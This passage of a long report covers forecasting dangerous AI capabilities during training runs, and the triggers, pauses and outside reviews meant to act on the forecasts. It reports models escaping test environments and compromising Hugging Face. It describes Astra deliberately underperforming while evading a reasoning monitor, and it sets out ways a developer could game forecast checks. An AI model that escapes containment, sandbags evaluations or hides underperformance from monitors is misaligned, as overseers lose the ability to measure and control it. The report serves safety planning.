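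The measurements might also be misleading. OpenAI changed how its models split text with GPT-4o in 2024, so that change can't have caused a break in 2026. It could have exaggerated one, because splitting a passage into fewer tokens raises the loss per token, which would make the earlier trend look too flat. OpenAI also admits that its test text is small. Toby Ord objects that the text consists of code, which developers emphasize more when training recent models. Ivanov's results make this last problem seem less serious, since losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated.

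Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which is the best reason to think the break is at least partly real. According to Techkoll, METR finds the change at Anthropic less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. A backlog at OpenAI but not at Anthropic would explain this difference. A backlog and more computation probably explain much of OpenAI's break, and AI assistance may have added to it, but the published data can't show how much.

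Three METR researchers offer a hypothesis for why the capability scores didn't speed up as well. They suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores when the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from this skill and its later progress more from pretraining, the loss could improve faster while the scores kept to their old trend. A developer could test this on its own models by limiting all of them to the same number of tokens and checking whether the scores then follow the loss more closely.

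### Testing whether a trend has changed

A broken line will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more constants to adjust. A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that one could simply use the extra constant to fit the last model perfectly. One common safeguard is the *Bayesian information criterion (BIC)*, which charges a price for each constant:

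BIC = *n* ln(*RSS*/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of data points, *RSS* is the sum of the squared errors, and *k* is the number of fitted constants. A lower BIC is better. A line with one break has two more constants than a straight line, the date of the break and the second slope. With 13 models, the broken line has the lower BIC only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by about a third or more.

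This threshold is low for such a short series. If the true trend were straight, ordinary noise would meet it at least one time in six. With eight checkpoints, the required cut is about 40%, and noise would produce a cut that large at least one time in three.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses BIC to look for breaks but relies on a harder test, whether a curve can predict data it hasn't seen. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a broken line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and a curve that reaches infinity on a certain date. It fitted each curve to the earliest models and predicted the later ones, then repeated this with one more model in the fit each time. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also left out data points one at a time to see whether a different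 curve would come out best.

Epoch AI did this for four measures of capability. Progress had sped up on three of them: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons and a combined maths score. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch could tell from the data that progress had sped up, but not exactly how fast it had become.

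On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that recent RL hasn't focused on such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. A developer can make a similar comparison within a training run. If scores jump only on tests that allow tools and long answers, the RL stage is a more likely cause than the pretraining data.

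To copy Epoch AI's method, the developer should choose its candidate curves before the run and compare what each predicts for the next checkpoint. Eight checks often won't be enough to tell which curve predicts best. The loss gives many more data points because staff can measure it at every saved checkpoint, but neighbouring points are too closely related to count as separate evidence.

### Revising the projection

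Suppose staff find nothing wrong with the test or the run. The forecast was probably too low, but by less than 12 points, because chance has probably contributed to the gap. Bayes' rule gives an estimate of how much. The developer's forecasts usually miss by about 4 points, and the choice of tasks and the movement between checkpoints add about 2.9 points of noise to the score. If both errors are normally distributed and average zero, the best estimate of the forecast's error is

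12 × 4² / (4² + 2.9²) = 7.9 points

and the uncertainty that remains is

4 × 2.9 / √(4² + 2.9²) = 2.3 points

The formula attributes about two-thirds of the gap to the forecast, because forecast errors account for about two-thirds of the expected variance. A noisier test would reduce that share, and with 6 points of noise the corrected offset would be 3.7.

The check came halfway through the run, and the original forecast for the finished model was a 55% success rate. If the model stays 7.9 points ahead of forecast, it will finish at about 63%, above the danger threshold of 60%. The chance that its true success rate will end up above 60% was about 11% before the check and is now about 89%, assuming the lead stays the same.

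The calculation uses a normal distribution, which gives very large forecast errors almost no probability. In the previous section, a guess about how often abilities jump led to a 25% chance that this score reflected a 15-point jump. Including that possibility raises the corrected offset to 9.2 points and the final projection to 64%.

How the offset changes during the rest of the run matters much more:

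| After the halfway check | Score at 75% of the run | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Original projection | 49% | 55% |
| Offset shrinks steadily to nothing | 53% | 55% |
| Offset stays at 7.9 points | 57% | 63% |
| Offset grows in proportion to computation | 61% | 71% |

The offset could shrink if the model has learned early what the forecast expected it to learn late. It could grow if the new method helps more as training goes on. In that case the model would cross the danger threshold about 74% of the way through the run, compared with 88% if the offset stayed constant.

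People disagree about whether a change in method shifts the trend across models once or also makes it steeper. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the speedup from RL might stop once developers spent about as much computation on RL as on pretraining. The old trend would then continue, less than a year ahead of where it would have been. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index scores with different groups of models and found that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well. Epoch AI's best fit also had both a jump and a steeper slope. When a change in method has caused a mismatch, assuming a constant offset may therefore be too optimistic for safety planning.

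Staff can learn the cause sooner by testing earlier checkpoints than by waiting for the next check. That check, at 75% of the run, won't show which prediction is right, because the predictions in the table are only about 4 points apart there and the noise in a single score is 2.9 points. If the offset has been growing with computation, it should have been about 4 points at a quarter of the run and 6 points at three-eighths. If it was near zero at both and then jumped, staff should look for a change between three-eighths and halfway. These tests need only saved checkpoints, and staff can average scores from neighbouring ones to reduce the noise.

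Forecasters should update their estimate of the offset as new scores arrive. If the offset is constant and the model scores 58% at the 75% check, 9 points above the original projection, the estimated offset becomes 8.3 points with an uncertainty of 1.8 points. This assumes the noise in the two scores is unrelated, which won't be true if both tests use the same 400 tasks. Including some new tasks would make the second score more informative.

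### Rules for a revised forecast

The developer should keep the original forecast and compare every later checkpoint with it. It should record the revision as a separate forecast, with its date, its authors and the data they used. If the revision replaced the original, a later score of 57% would look normal, even though the model was still 8 points ahead of the forecast its safeguards were based on.

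Each revision also needs a reason and a prediction that could prove the reason wrong. For example, staff could write, "The new data mixture helps more than it did in the ladder, so coding scores will also be about 8 points above their projections at the next check." Writing only "The model is better than expected" isn't enough, because it gives no reason or prediction. If staff don't know the cause, they should write that down and carry forward more than one possible path, as in the table above.

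Staff can flag a suspected change in the trend while keeping the original forecast as their main estimate. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it kept the seven-month figure as its main estimate because it had only six models to go on. *METR Time Horizons* reports that data from more models later confirmed the faster trend, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months. A developer shouldn't wait for such confirmation before it accounts for a possible speedup in its safety planning.

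The developer must never widen a band just to bring a surprising result inside it. The score of 52% was outside a band of 9.6 points either way, and it stays on record as a warning even if staff later understand it. The developer can, however, revise the forecast by moving the centre of the band for the remaining checks. If the offset were certain to persist, the new band could also be narrower, at 7.3 points either way, because staff have learned something about the forecast's error. Staff can't be certain of that, so keeping the old width is more sensible.

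A large miss can still be a good reason to use a wider band for the next run. Suppose the developer had only five past residuals, averaging zero, with a typical size of 4.9 points. Adding the miss of 12 points raises the typical size to 6.6, and the next band should be wider to match. The developer still calculates the width by the same rule, but with one more result. If the developer left out the miss because staff had since explained it, the forecasting record would look better than it was.

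When the run ends, staff should score every version of the forecast against the finished model, including the versions they abandoned. If the original forecast is more accurate than the revisions in run after run, staff have been reacting to noise and should revise less often.

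## When a mismatch calls for extra safety measures

After the halfway check, the hypothetical developer expects its finished model to solve about 63% of the security tasks instead of 55%. If the danger threshold is 60%, the developer needs stronger safeguards. If the threshold is 65%, the revised forecast is still below it, and the residual of 12 points is within the action limit of 13.5. A developer that looked only at the residual could then finish its inquiry and carry on.

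But the model is now about 30 times as likely to cross the threshold. The original forecast had a typical error of 4 points, which put 65% two and a half standard deviations away:

(65 − 55) / 4 = 2.5, or a chance of about 0.6%

The revised forecast is higher, and its typical error is only 2.3 points:

(65 − 62.9) / 2.3 = 0.9, or a chance of about 18%

The safety response should depend on the chance that the finished model crosses the threshold, because the same residual can matter a great deal or hardly at all. If the threshold were 70%, the 12-point surprise would leave that chance at about 0.1%. The developer would need to look into its forecasting error, but there would not yet be a safety problem. A residual of zero can also be worrying. If the developer had originally forecast 63% for the finished model and the halfway score had matched its projection exactly, the chance of crossing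 65% would be about 20%.

The residual still needs its own limit, because the chance of crossing comes from the forecast, and a score beyond the action limit suggests that the forecast is badly wrong.

### What the 18% depends on

The calculation assumes that forecast errors follow a normal distribution, that staff haven't missed a fault in the test, and that the model stays 7.9 points ahead of the original forecast. It also assumes that nobody can get more out of the model than the developer's testers did. If better tools added 3 points to the final score, the chance of crossing would be 64%. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules, treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

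The developer also has to express its danger threshold as a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives examples for biology, based on the scores of human experts. On a virology test, the threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56%. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the threshold is 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success to get an upper bound. Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI kept its stronger biology safeguards as a precaution. A developer that uses such thresholds should forecast the upper bound as well.

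### How much time is left

The chance of crossing by the end of the run doesn't tell the developer how soon it has to act. Suppose the run lasts 100 days and a full test takes 14, so staff have the halfway result on day 64. The safeguards that the policy requires at 65% take another 20 days and will be ready on day 84. For each path from the previous section, the table gives the chance that the model has already crossed the threshold by a certain day:

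| After the halfway check | Day 75 | Day 84 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead shrinks to nothing | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Lead stays at 7.9 points | Near 0% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Lead grows with computation | 12% | 44% | 89% |
| Weighted average | 3% | 11% | 31% |

The average gives a weight of one half to the constant lead and a quarter to each of the others. Those weights are guesses, and the 11% depends on them because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the lead is growing.

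The developer doesn't have to stop training immediately, because the chance of crossing the threshold by day 75 is only 3%. It has 11 days to test saved checkpoints from earlier in the run, which should show whether the lead has been growing. If it hasn't, the chance of crossing before the safeguards are ready drops below 1%, and training can continue. If staff still can't tell, the developer can stop on day 75 and resume on day 84, losing nine days. Faster testing might have avoided this pause, because the safeguards would have been ready on day 75 if staff had reported an early result on day 55.

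Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares a company that waits for clear danger to a driver who brakes only near the edge of a cliff. The brakes may work less well than expected. In the example, the braking distance corresponds to the 20 days that the safeguards take, and such projects often run late. If the safeguards took 30 days, the chance of crossing the threshold before they were ready would double to about 23%.

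### A graded response

When the chance of crossing is 18%, more than four alarms in five will be false, meaning the model will finish below the threshold and won't have needed the precautions. The early responses therefore have to be cheap. As in the section on the band's width, suppose that a dangerous model without proper safeguards does $100 million of damage. A measure that costs $2 million and prevents that damage is worth taking when the chance of crossing is above 2%. No developer appears to have published a set of triggers like the one below, and the amounts are invented.

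| Response | Trigger | Who decides | Time allowed | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tests | A score beyond the warning limit | Head of testing | Start the same day, report within 14 days | A few days of staff time |
| Closer checkpoints | 1% chance of crossing by the end of the run | Head of testing | From the next saved checkpoint | $1 million of computation |
| Tighter security, restricted internal use | 2% chance of crossing by the end of the run | Head of security | Restrict access within a day, finish before the earliest likely crossing | $2 million and slower research |
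| Pause | 5% chance of crossing before the safeguards are ready, or a score beyond the action limit | Head of safety or head of security, either one alone | One day from the trigger | $5 million |
| Resuming | Conditions written before the run | Chief executive, after written advice from the head of safety | No deadline | Further delay |

The score of 52% triggers the first three responses at once. It also triggers a pause unless staff can show that the lead isn't growing. The developer can delay the pause until day 75 if it sets that date on day 64.

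The extra tests should address whatever the decision depends on. Here, that means using earlier checkpoints to learn whether the lead is growing, and better tools to learn whether the real score is a few points higher. More closely spaced checkpoints take a lot of computation if staff finish a copy of the model each time, about 4% of the pretraining computation per copy based on NVIDIA's estimate. Staff may therefore prefer to use averaged weights between the main tests.

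Security comes before a pause because thieves can steal a model that has stopped training. Westover notes that they could also steal the methods behind it, even if the company never released a dangerous model. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists measures for Astra that include isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever it acts as an agent. OpenAI also added alignment tests that a model has to pass before staff can use it, and only some staff can use it at first.

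Whoever decides must be able to act in time. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. That works for a planned release but may be too slow for a score that comes in on a Friday night. In the table, either of two people can stop the run, but restarting it requires the chief executive's approval and written advice, because a mistaken restart could do far more harm than the few days lost to a mistaken stop.

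Each deadline also needs a default action for the developer to take if staff haven't found an answer by then. Operating specifications for US power reactors, for example, require staff to compare the core's measured reactivity (how readily it sustains a chain reaction) with the predicted value. If the two differ by more than a fixed limit, staff have a fixed time to redo the analysis, show that the core is still safe to run, and set any restrictions it needs. If they can't, they have to shut the reactor down, without anyone needing to argue for it. Physicists can predict reactivity much more precisely than anyone can predict a hacking score, so an AI developer needs wider limits, but it can use the same kind of default.

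OpenAI describes a similar default for a different kind of alarm in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

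### Deciding to resume

A developer that hasn't written down what would end a pause will probably end it under commercial pressure. In the example, the natural condition is that the safeguards required at 65% are working. The developer should build them for a final score of 71%, the highest plausible result, rather than for the middle forecast of 63%.

Staff should also attack the safeguards before relying on them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to test its own containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. A developer that only checked whether the planned controls were installed would have missed these weaknesses.

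A lower score on a retest is a poor reason to resume, because the model might be underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had missed on purpose, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show whether it would do this unprompted. But a similar drop of 16 points would have turned the invented developer's 52% into 36%, which is below the projection.

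Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that this is unlikely to change soon. This is a serious problem for a pause meant to last until the model is proven safe. It is less serious for a nine-day pause while staff finish a list of security work, because they can check whether the work is done, though they would still not know whether the list was long enough.

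### What company policies require

Company policies mostly cover thresholds that a model has reached or might have reached, and they contain little about forecasts. In December 2025, METR found that eight of the twelve policies it covered set conditions for halting development, and nine for halting a release. Meta, for example, promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also among the eight, but Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

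OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of danger threshold, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Google DeepMind has *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets them by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities each would require.

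The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. METR reports that at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached yet. This is useful for forecasting, because before each training run a developer could estimate the probability that the model will reach that tier, then update the estimate at every checkpoint.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published partly as its public summary for the Code, contains no capability forecasts. OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they will be. Its only illustration is that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI doesn't say how unlikely a crossing must be to count as ruled out. In the example, a developer with a 1% cut-off would treat the 65% threshold as crossed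 after the halfway check, but one with a 20% cut-off would not.

The timing of the tests is another gap. OpenAI runs the main set of tests in that framework before deployment, but a capability can emerge and become dangerous during training. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. The institute wants to help companies develop better practices but isn't trying to make them compulsory.

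### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI's Astra, in the summer of 2026, is the best public example of a model gaining a capability before the safeguards for it were in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading company delaying a model specifically because of hacking concerns.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
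|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models escape a test environment and compromise parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models and keeps its largest planned RL run on hold |
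| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large RL run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is at the Critical level |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

A model is at the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI had only expert opinions and results from a few days of tests. It acted on them without waiting for proof, in line with its framework.

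OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web file.

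These tests were good enough to show whether Astra had reached the threshold, but they would have been a poor basis for a projection, because Astra reached the ceiling of ExploitBench and a score of 50% on the 20 newer tasks would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

The safeguards were late. On 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to environments that met the new rules. The large RL run restarted three weeks after that announcement, and OpenAI had already begun tightening its security after the July incident. A developer should probably assume that such safeguards take at least three weeks, and longer if it is starting from scratch.

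OpenAI gives the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons for slowing down, and mentions no forecast. Its posts and the system card compare Astra with earlier models and with OpenAI's danger thresholds, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison with any forecast made before training. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra was stronger than OpenAI expected or whether OpenAI expected this and hadn't prepared in time. A company needs better forecasts to fix the first problem and needs to act on the forecasts it already has to fix the second.

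OpenAI prepared earlier on another occasion, announcing stronger safeguards for biology in June 2025 while its models were still approaching the High level. This was a kind of forecast, but OpenAI gave no probability or date that anyone could check later.

### Safety cases for training runs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Most people have applied the idea to AI deployment, which is the setting described in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published four weeks after the Critical finding, applies it to training. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on their most advanced models.

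OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complications nobody has seen before. It doubts that developers can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run training, and how to investigate model misbehavior.

A projection would fit well into such a document. The invented developer could argue that its model will stay below 65% until day 84 and that the safeguards will be ready by then. Its evidence would be the forecast, the record of past errors and the latest residual. It would also list what would invalidate the argument, such as a score beyond the warning limit or a delay in the security work. If any of these occurred, the developer would have to write a new argument before training continued. OpenAI already does something like this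 in its governance framework, where it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold.

Westover thinks requiring safety cases is currently the wrong way to slow AI development. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, even in theory. Companies will therefore rely on loose judgement and, under pressure to continue, will get dangerous models approved anyway. The result would be much the same as having no rule, except that companies could say their models had been approved.

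This objection is weaker against the argument in the example, which is only that the model won't reach a certain score by a certain day. Later scores will show whether that was right, and a developer with a poor record will find it harder to make the same argument next time. Once the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to argue instead that people can control the model, and Westover's objection applies in full to that argument. A developer can use a forecast to estimate how long it has before it needs that harder argument.

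Any rule that penalizes high scores can also discourage testing. Westover warns that developers might avoid risky tests, such as hacking exercises, so that they never see a result that would stop them. To make this less likely, a developer can fix the tests and tools in advance and commit to pausing if a test is missed.

### The cost of stopping alone

A developer that pauses may lose ground to rivals that don't. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic dropped its pledge, it argued that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while the others raced ahead. Westover raises a similar worry that a long pause could let an adversary country build powerful AI first.

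The strength of this objection depends mostly on the length of the pause. In the example, a halt lasts nine days. AI time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, so nine days is about a twelfth of a doubling. OpenAI's two-week pause was about an eighth, and Astra came out less than a month after OpenAI first raised the alarm. If the developer sets its action limit so that one healthy run in twenty crosses it, and each halt lasts nine days, false alarms delay a healthy run by about half a day on average, which seems unlikely to make a company lose its position.

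The objection is much stronger against a pause with no end date. A developer that stopped until it could prove its model safe might wait for years, and its influence over how others build AI would shrink. Westover agrees that pausing too long is dangerous but thinks American companies have some time to pause, because he estimates that the US leads China by several months. He also thinks stopping early would help, because a company that makes a real sacrifice now is more believable than one that promises to stop later, and its rivals have more reason to agree to limits of their own.

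Companies have so far preferred to slow down rather than stop. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some releases or work, "but neither is stopping." Shared rules would make stopping less risky for each company, since it would know that its competitors faced the same limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further, according to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI hasn't yet proposed where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

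A single developer can reduce the delay without waiting for such an agreement. Most of the delay in the example comes from the 14 days of testing and the 20 days of security work, and the developer can start some of that work before it knows whether it will be necessary. If it had begun the security work at the start of the run, when the chance of crossing was only 0.6%, it would have spent $2 million on a precaution that was probably unnecessary. Its own rule didn't justify that spending at 0.6%, but would have at a starting chance of 3%, and then the later surprise wouldn't have delayed training.

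## Checks by people outside the developer

In the example, one company makes the forecast, sets the band, runs the test and pays for any delay. Even honest staff may prefer a result inside the band, because a high residual means more tests and perhaps a pause. There are easier ways to get such a result than falsifying a score.

The simplest way for a developer to avoid scrutiny is to forecast too high. Suppose extrapolating from the ladder of small models gives 40% for the halfway checkpoint, but the developer files a projection of 48%, and the model then scores 52%. The residual should be 12 points, which is past the warning limit of 9.6, but it is recorded as 4 points, so nobody looks into it.

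If the developer inflates the whole path, it may have to start security work early. Adding 8 points to the forecast for the finished model raises it from 55% to 63%, and raises the chance of crossing a danger threshold of 65% from 0.6% to about 31%. Under the developer's own rules, that is more than enough to require starting the security work at once. A developer that wanted to avoid both the warning and the expense would inflate only the middle of the path. The forecast gain in the second half of the run would then be just 7 points, compared with 15 based on the ladder, and an outsider who had the ladder's results would notice the difference.

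A developer could also overstate its forecasting error. If it gives its typical error as 10 points instead of 4.9, the warning limit moves to 19.6 points above the forecast, and a score of 52% falls well within it. Or it could test several neighbouring checkpoints and report only the lowest score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest of five will on average be 1.7 points below their mean. A model that averages 51% could then be reported at 49.3%, just under the original limit of 49.6%.

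### Scoring past forecasts

A record of old forecasts exposes the first two tricks, provided the score takes account of both accuracy and sharpness, meaning how narrow a range the forecaster committed to. One suitable penalty is

penalty = ln σ + (score − forecast)² / (2σ²)

where σ is the typical error the forecaster stated in advance. The second term punishes misses and the first punishes vagueness. This is the *logarithmic score* with a constant left out, and lower is better. The table gives the long-run results for three developers whose honest forecasts would all miss by 4.9 points on average in the statistical sense, with no lean in either direction:

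| What the developer files | Average residual | Scores inside the 95% band | Width of the band | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its honest forecast | 0 | 95% | 19 points | 2.09 |
| A forecast 8 points too high | −8 | 63% | 19 points | 3.42 |
| An honest centre with a stated error of 10 points | 0 | Nearly 100% | 39 points | 2.42 |

Someone who only counted how often the band held would rank the third developer first. The penalty puts it behind the honest one.

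Scoring a single run can favor an inflated forecast over an honest one. On the run where the model scored 52%, the inflated forecast of 48% gets a penalty of 1.9 and the honest forecast of 40% gets 4.6, because the inflated forecast was closer. Detecting the inflation takes a series of runs. After five, an average residual of −8 would be more than three standard errors from zero. Eight checks within one run can't replace a series of runs, because they share a forecasting error.

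### What an outsider needs to see

A developer could also forecast honestly for years and then inflate one projection before the run it is most worried about. An outsider can't detect this from the developer's good record and has to rebuild the forecast from the same ladder results, so the dated file has to come with its data and code.

An outside checker needs the exact version of each test and enough of the model's transcripts to regrade a sample. They also need the results for every checkpoint tested, including repeated and abandoned tests, and a list of every checkpoint saved, so they can see which ones have no results. A log of changes to the data, the learning rate and the RL stage lets them tell whether the forecast was bad or the run had departed from the plan. They need the reason and date for each revision of the forecast, because a revision counts for much more if it was written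 before the score came in.

Raw results matter even when nobody is cheating. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. The survey was also small, and its questions were too coarse. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A developer would make the same kind of mistake if it recorded a missing checkpoint test as "within the band".

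### Who should see it

Full publication lets anyone repeat the check, including people the company would not have chosen. It also gives rivals a good idea of what the next model will do and what it cost. Once test tasks are public, they can also end up in training data. A company could publish the projection and the scores but withhold the tasks, though readers then couldn't tell whether the test had changed.

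A regulator could receive everything in confidence. It could compare several companies' forecasting records and, if the law allowed, demand a file a company was reluctant to share. The public would have to trust that the regulator had enough skilled staff to find an inflated curve and that it would report it.

An independent evaluator is more likely to have the skills, but usually needs the company's permission. A developer could combine these arrangements by depositing the projection with an evaluator before training, giving a regulator the full file, and publishing the forecast and its score some months after the run, when rivals would learn less from it. Evaluator access is the easiest of the three to judge from the public record, because METR has now reviewed Anthropic several times on different terms.

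### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a separate review of what Anthropic had written about that subject in its August risk report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

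Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with figures on pretraining, RL, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also lists "forecasts of a future model's metrics". This appears to be the closest any outsider has publicly come to seeing a projection before the result. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

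METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its findings did depend on it, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa quotes its admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

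METR's reviews had very different terms:

| Review in 2026 | Evidence METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and 10 working days of testing | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
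| Speed of AI research, November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public facts, and did so heavily |

The second row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call relatively lightweight. Reviewers may see little worth hiding in a lightweight review, so a review with no redactions can be less informative than a heavily redacted one. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable, though. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies held back nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so. But the pilot was about whether AI agents inside the companies might slip out of control, which reveals less about how to build a better model.

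METR's main finding in November was that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) summarised this as developing AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. Most of the team agreed with the claim, and METR said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it.

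The part that outsiders can examine is the trend in Anthropic's capability index. METR's estimates for it depend a good deal on how it did the analysis:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

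The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or method. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain. An outsider checking a training run has the same problem of incomplete evidence if the developer shows only the checkpoints it later released.

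Readers could test some of this from the published chart, as dprkay did by refitting it, but a chart can't show why scores rose. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, and it rules out faster growth in training computation as the cause. In the published report, one Anthropic researcher prefers another explanation, which appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

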